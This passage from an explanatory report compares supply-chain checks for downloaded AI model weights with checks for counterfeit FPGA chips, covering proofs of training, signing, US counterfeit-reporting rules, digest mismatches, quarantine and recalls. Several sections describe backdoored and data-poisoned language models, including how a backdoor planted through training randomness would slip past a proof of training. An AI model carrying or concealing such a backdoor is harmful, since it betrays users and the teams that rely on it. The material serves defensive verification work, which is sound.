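A proof of training would let an outsider check how a model was trained without relying on the developer's word. In the cryptographic version, the developer runs the training and produces a mathematical proof that it followed the stated procedure on the stated data. A verifier can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle when training already costs millions of dollars.

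The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The weight-access backdoor changes only these numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure exactly, so a proof that ignored them would not detect it. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several organisations could generate them together, which keeps the result fair as long as one of them is honest. Both options suit a customer who commissions a model and specifies how to train it. The team is downloading a finished model, so it had no say in the procedure or the random numbers.

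Rerunning only parts of the training would take less compute. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and an auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training between the saved copies, and compares the results. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 saved copies of the weights would take 140 terabytes, and the auditor would need further data to resume training. Repeating ten intervals takes about 1% of the compute used for the original training. But if the developer tampered with only one interval, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it.

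As with quantised copies, rounding differences would force the auditor to accept a near match, which leaves some room for tampering. The auditor would also need the training data, which many developers are unwilling to share.

Even a perfect proof that the dataset produced the weights would not have exposed the poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because those documents were part of the dataset. The proof would help later if somebody discovered a set of poisoned web pages, because a developer with a reliable record of its data could look up which of its models trained on them.

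### Provenance when the developer is at fault

One view is that provenance is of little use against a malicious or careless developer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may have a backdoor. A team's provenance checks will pass if a malicious developer signs a backdoored model and a false training record with the same key, or if a careless developer signs a poisoned model in good faith.

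Even when provenance checks don't reveal a backdoor, they can help trace its origin once somebody finds it. Without a signature or a trusted digest, the developer, the hub, whoever converted the model, and the company's own administrators are all suspects. If the files match the signed release, the backdoor was there when the developer signed, unless someone stole the signing key. Records of each stage of development could narrow the search to the data, the training or the steps before publication.

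CoSAI argues that signing makes developers accountable, because users who catch one in a false claim can stop trusting its other claims. That threat matters more to a large company than to someone with an anonymous account, who can start again under a new name. But CoSAI goes too far in saying that signing helps make developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A developer can use its signature to show that a tampered copy is not its own work, but the signature also makes a faulty release harder to disown.

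Digests also let companies confirm that they are testing the same files, so any company that finds a backdoor can warn the others. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 0.5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. This works only for triggers that people might plausibly come across, so having 1,000 companies instead of one doesn't help find a backdoor that requires a secret key.

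Comparing digests with other users also stops a developer from secretly giving one customer a special version. A backdoor aimed at the team would have to be in everyone's copy, where researchers could look for it.

The team should therefore give more weight to who the developer is and what it stands to lose than to how detailed its signed records are. The team can also limit the damage a backdoor could do by restricting what the model can do. A backdoor can do much less harm in a model that only drafts text for an employee to read before using it than in one that can run commands on the company's servers.

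## What to do when a check fails

A failed check can turn out to be a false alarm, an honest mistake or a fraud, and the buyer seldom knows which at first, so it makes sense to begin with steps that do little harm if the item is genuine.

### Quarantining a suspect lot

Suppose the laboratory opens five of the company's 600 broker FPGAs and finds the wrong die in two, and the company has already put 188 of the chips on boards, as in the hypothetical custody log. The company should stop using the chips in assembly, lock up the rest of the lot, and tell whoever runs the boards. Whether to switch the boards off depends on what a failure would do. A flight computer should come out of service immediately, but a classroom kit can stay in use until the company gets a second opinion.

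The quarantine has to cover the whole lot, including chips that passed inspection, because the inspection may have missed some fakes. The container needs a label with the date and the reason for the quarantine. Otherwise, someone short of parts months later may see chips that look fine and put them back on the shelf.

The company should also keep the opened chips, packaging, certificates, photographs, emails and payment records. It should leave most of the suspect chips untouched, since the manufacturer, another laboratory or a criminal investigator may want to test some.

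The broker may offer a refund if the company sends the chips back. The company would recover the $90,000 it paid for 600 chips at $150 each, but it would lose its evidence, and the broker could sell the chips to another customer. A buyer can avoid this choice by agreeing with the seller in the original order that suspected counterfeits will be refunded without being returned.

It is normal to return parts with ordinary defects. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies most of the US military's repair parts, searches its stock for parts reported as defective, returns them to the contractor where appropriate, and obtains restitution, according to GAO. Suspect counterfeits need different treatment, and the federal reporting clause requires contractors to keep them, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.246-26 Reporting Nonconforming Items*.

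### Confirming the finding and tracing the other chips

The company should first call the manufacturer, which can recognise its own dies. If the manufacturer will not help, a second laboratory can repeat the tests. The company can mix a few of its 400 authorised chips with the suspect ones without telling the laboratory which are which. If the laboratory flags the authorised chips too, its method may be at fault.

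Meanwhile, the company can trace all 600 chips in the lot. Five went to the laboratory, 188 are on boards and 407 should be in the stockroom. It should also recheck anything else it bought from the same broker. It cannot trace chips the broker sold to other customers, who will only find out if somebody warns them.

### US reporting duties in 2026

The Department of Defense manages the main US government channel for such warnings, a database of problem parts called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). According to Class Weekly's *Information Collection Request*, the reporting clause, FAR 52.246-26, requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer in writing within 60 days of learning, or having reason to suspect, that something it bought for delivery to the government is counterfeit. The clause also requires certain contractors to report to GIDEP within 60 days.

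The time limit runs from when the company first suspects a problem. If the laboratory sends its first result on 1 March, the company has until 30 April, even if the manufacturer has not replied by then. A warning from a customer or another third party can also start the time limit.

Not every government contract contains the clause. *46.317 Reporting Nonconforming Items*, the section that tells officials when to use it, covers:

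- items that have to meet higher-level quality standards
- items that the contracting officer considers critical, where the clause is appropriate
- electronic parts, and products containing them, in defence purchases above a set value
- services in which the contractor supplies any of these.

The clause exempts commercial products that the government buys under its simplified commercial rules, and medical devices already subject to the Food and Drug Administration's reporting rules. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors, with similar exceptions (FindLaw, *48.52.246-26 Reporting Nonconforming Items*). An agency may choose to file the GIDEP reports itself, in which case the contractor reports to the agency.

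Before the 2019 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) rule, the duty to report counterfeits covered only electronic parts under defence contracts, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Rule Expands Counterfeit Reporting Obligations* (2019). The government took more than five years to finish the rule and narrowed it considerably during that time. It argued in the final notice (Federal Register, 2019) that shared reports reduce the risk of counterfeits entering the supply chain.

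Since February 2026, defence contracting officers have used a rewritten version of FAR part 46. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps a section on reporting (46.317), and its definition of a counterfeit covers items of any kind. The new text is still interim. Part 46 is not among the twenty parts for which the government proposed permanent rules in June 2026, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

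Another June proposal would make FAR sections expire after four years unless a statute requires them or the government renews them. Section 46.317 cites a statute only for the duty on defence electronics, so the wider duty could expire. A contractor should follow the clause in its own contract.

A company with no government contract can still report to ERAI, which accepts free reports from non-members and hides the reporting company's identity. If the company suspects fraud against the US Navy, it can also contact the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which has investigated counterfeit chips. *Economic Crimes Field Office Battles Product Substitution in DON Acquisitions*, published by the US military news service DVIDS, advises people to include the contract number, supporting documents and the names of witnesses.

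### Who pays under defence contracts

The contractor usually pays. Congress decided in 2011 that certain contractors could not charge the government for counterfeit electronic parts or for the work of replacing them. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) gives three conditions for an exception, all of which the contractor had to meet at that time:

1. The Department of Defense had approved the contractor's system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits.
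2. The government had supplied the parts.
3. The contractor had notified the government within 60 days of becoming aware of the problem.

The department later widened the second condition to include parts bought under its sourcing rules. *246.870-2 Policy* still refers contractors to the cost rule, DFARS 231.205-71, and anyone hoping to claim costs should read the rule's current wording.

Assuming a replacement FPGA costs $3,000 per board, replacing it on all 188 boards would cost $564,000. A contractor that met the other two conditions but sent its notice on day 61 would have to pay the full amount.

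The government replaces counterfeits from its own stock free of charge and will consider extending the delivery date if the replacement caused a delay.

Under rules the Department of Defense has applied since February 2026, the contracting officer must ask the contractor for a free repair or replacement if a defect appears after the warranty has expired, seems to be the contractor's fault, and has no other remedy under the contract. The rules do not require the contractor to agree.

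Large contractors subject to the government's cost accounting standards must have an acceptable system for detecting counterfeits, including procedures for quarantine and reporting. If they don't, the contracting officer may withhold payments or withdraw approval of their purchasing system, on top of any repair bill. A private buyer can rely only on its purchase contract, which may be of no use if the broker has gone out of business.

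### GAO's 2016 findings on reporting

In 2016, GAO found that defence reporting was very uneven. Contractors and agencies filed 526 GIDEP reports of suspect counterfeits in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, but only 43 came from government agencies. DLA filed nine, and the Army and Air Force filed none, saying they relied on their contractors.

Another defence database suggests that many cases never reached GIDEP. It held 268 reports labelled as suspect counterfeits, but only ten had clearly gone on to GIDEP. Some of the others may have been false alarms, although defence officials agreed that at least some should have gone to GIDEP. ERAI received over 4,000 reports in the same period, more than seven times GIDEP's total, but this is weaker evidence of missing reports because ERAI also covers commercial industry and GAO did not check its data.

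Agencies disagreed about how much evidence a report needed. A Navy centre scored each part on its test results, which generally took between a week and a month. DLA first reported suspect parts only as "nonconforming" and waited for a criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years, before calling them counterfeit. A buyer checking GIDEP in the meantime would have learned that something was wrong with the part, but not that it might be fake.

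Even the reports that agencies did file often failed to reach the companies that could use them, because only government users could read 29 of the 43. Many contractors' reports left out the supplier's name, and some contractors told GAO that they feared a lawsuit if a part proved genuine. The 2011 law protects contractors who make a reasonable effort to check, but contractors disagreed about whether that protection was enough.

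GAO made four recommendations and has since marked all of them as implemented. In December 2016 the department clarified how it would assess contractors' detection systems. It did not address the other three until August 2022, when it issued an instruction covering oversight, the evidence needed for a report, and when to restrict access. According to GAO, the instruction gives general guidance on evidence and refers to other standards for the details. *Fake parts* (Losey and Gould, 2022) described a renewed emphasis on reporting in December 2022. The department now has rules on these points, but another count like GAO's would be needed to show whether agencies report more.

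### Finding out why a digest does not match

The team with the 70-billion-parameter model can investigate a failed check much more cheaply, as long as nobody loads the file in the meantime. These steps, in order, separate the likely causes:

1. Check the comparison itself. Someone may have used a different hash function, or a reference value for another revision or format. Hash the file a second time as well. If the two results differ, the drive or memory may be faulty.
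2. Compare the file's size with the publisher's. A shorter file is probably an incomplete download. If a weight file is only about 130 bytes long, it is probably a pointer, a small text file that Git leaves in place of a large one when the user has not installed the extension for large files.
3. Download the file again, at the same revision, into an empty folder. At one gigabit a second, a 4.7-gigabyte file takes less than 40 seconds. If the new copy matches the reference value, something changed the first copy during or after the download. If it has the same wrong digest as the first, the hub or a cache is supplying a different file.
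4. Compare the lists of files. Download tools sometimes add files of their own, and a publisher may leave its README out of the manifest. An unexpected script or a missing chat template is more serious.
5. Look through the repository's history. If an earlier revision matches the reference value, somebody has uploaded a new version since.
6. Ask the developer about that upload, using contact details from its own website.

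The upload history alone cannot show that a new version is legitimate, because an upload through a stolen account looks the same as one from the developer. The team should ask the developer to confirm the upload, unless the new version has a signature from the expected signer or its digest appears on the developer's website. Once the team has any of these confirmations, it can review the files as an ordinary new release. If the developer denies making the upload or does not answer, the team should treat the files as tampered with.

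Two results call for immediate action. One is a different file under the same pinned commit, because a commit's contents should never change. The other is a file that matched when the team downloaded it but no longer does. Unless the drive is failing, someone has probably changed the file inside the company.

If the team has an older verified copy, it can also compare the two files tensor by tensor. A safetensors file begins with a header that can hold notes, so a publisher who corrects a note changes the digest without changing any weights. A change to only a few tensors would be harder to explain.

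### Isolating the model and going back

The team should move the suspect files to storage that no server can load from, and keep them with the download records and access logs. Deleting them would destroy the evidence. If anyone has loaded a pickle file or run a script from the suspect copy, the team should assume that an attacker controlled that machine, disconnect it, preserve its disk, and replace every password and key stored on it.

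Servers can then go back to the last verified revision. The team should take that revision from its own mirror, check it again, and restore the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template together. An older release may have faults that the developer has since fixed, so somebody should read the release notes before the switch. If one of those faults is serious, it may be safer to leave the service off.

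Restoring the model does not undo what the altered one did. If the servers check their files once a week, the altered model may have been in use for up to seven days. The team should review the code it wrote and the decisions it influenced in that time.

### Warning others and revoking a key

The team should report the failure to the developer and the hub, including the account name, revision, time of download, and expected and actual digests. The developer can use these details to check its own copy without the suspect file. The hub can disable the page, as Hugging Face did with the false copy of OpenAI's privacy filter.

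If the altered files carry a valid signature, the developer may have lost control of its key. What it should do next depends on how it signs:

| Signing method | What the developer does | What users have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | Announces that the key is no longer valid, and publishes a new one | Remove the old key from their software |
| Certificate from an authority | Asks the authority to revoke the certificate | Use software that checks for revocation |
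| Sigstore | Recovers the login account, and lists the false signatures | Reject the files on that list |

Revoking a key works only if users' software receives the revocation notice. A server with no internet connection will keep accepting the revoked key until someone updates the server. With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key to revoke, so the thief's signatures will still pass verification and users have to block the signed files by digest.

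The developer should then search the transparency log for other signatures that the thief made. With a long-lived key, the developer searches for the public key. Sigstore uses a new key for every signature, so the developer searches for the signer's login identity instead. Any entry that does not match the developer's release records is suspect, and users need its digest. If the thief copied a long-lived key, a clean search does not rule out other forgeries, because the thief could have signed files without logging them. Users who accept only logged signatures are protected against unlogged forgeries.

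### Recalling chips and recalling files

A company with good records can hope to find all 600 chips, since they can be in at most 600 places. Recovering them is expensive because someone has to remove each board, replace the chip and test the result.

A model file can be copied without limit. One download can become fifty copies on a company's servers, and the hub will have no record of them. The developer can take down the page but cannot delete the copies. It cannot count them either, because download figures include repeated downloads by scripts and omit copies that people pass on. Quantised and fine-tuned versions are even harder to find, because their digests will not match a published list of bad files.

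A file recall is much easier than a hardware recall for each user who hears about it. The user can hash their copy in minutes and, if it matches a bad digest, delete it and download a free replacement. The developer's main task is therefore to publicise the bad digests as widely as possible, including to anyone known to have converted the model.

Models available only through an API are much easier to recall, because the provider can replace the model on all its own servers. The team can get some of the same control by making every internal copy from its mirror and recording which servers have loaded which digest. It can then find all its own copies, as the chip company can find its 188 boards.
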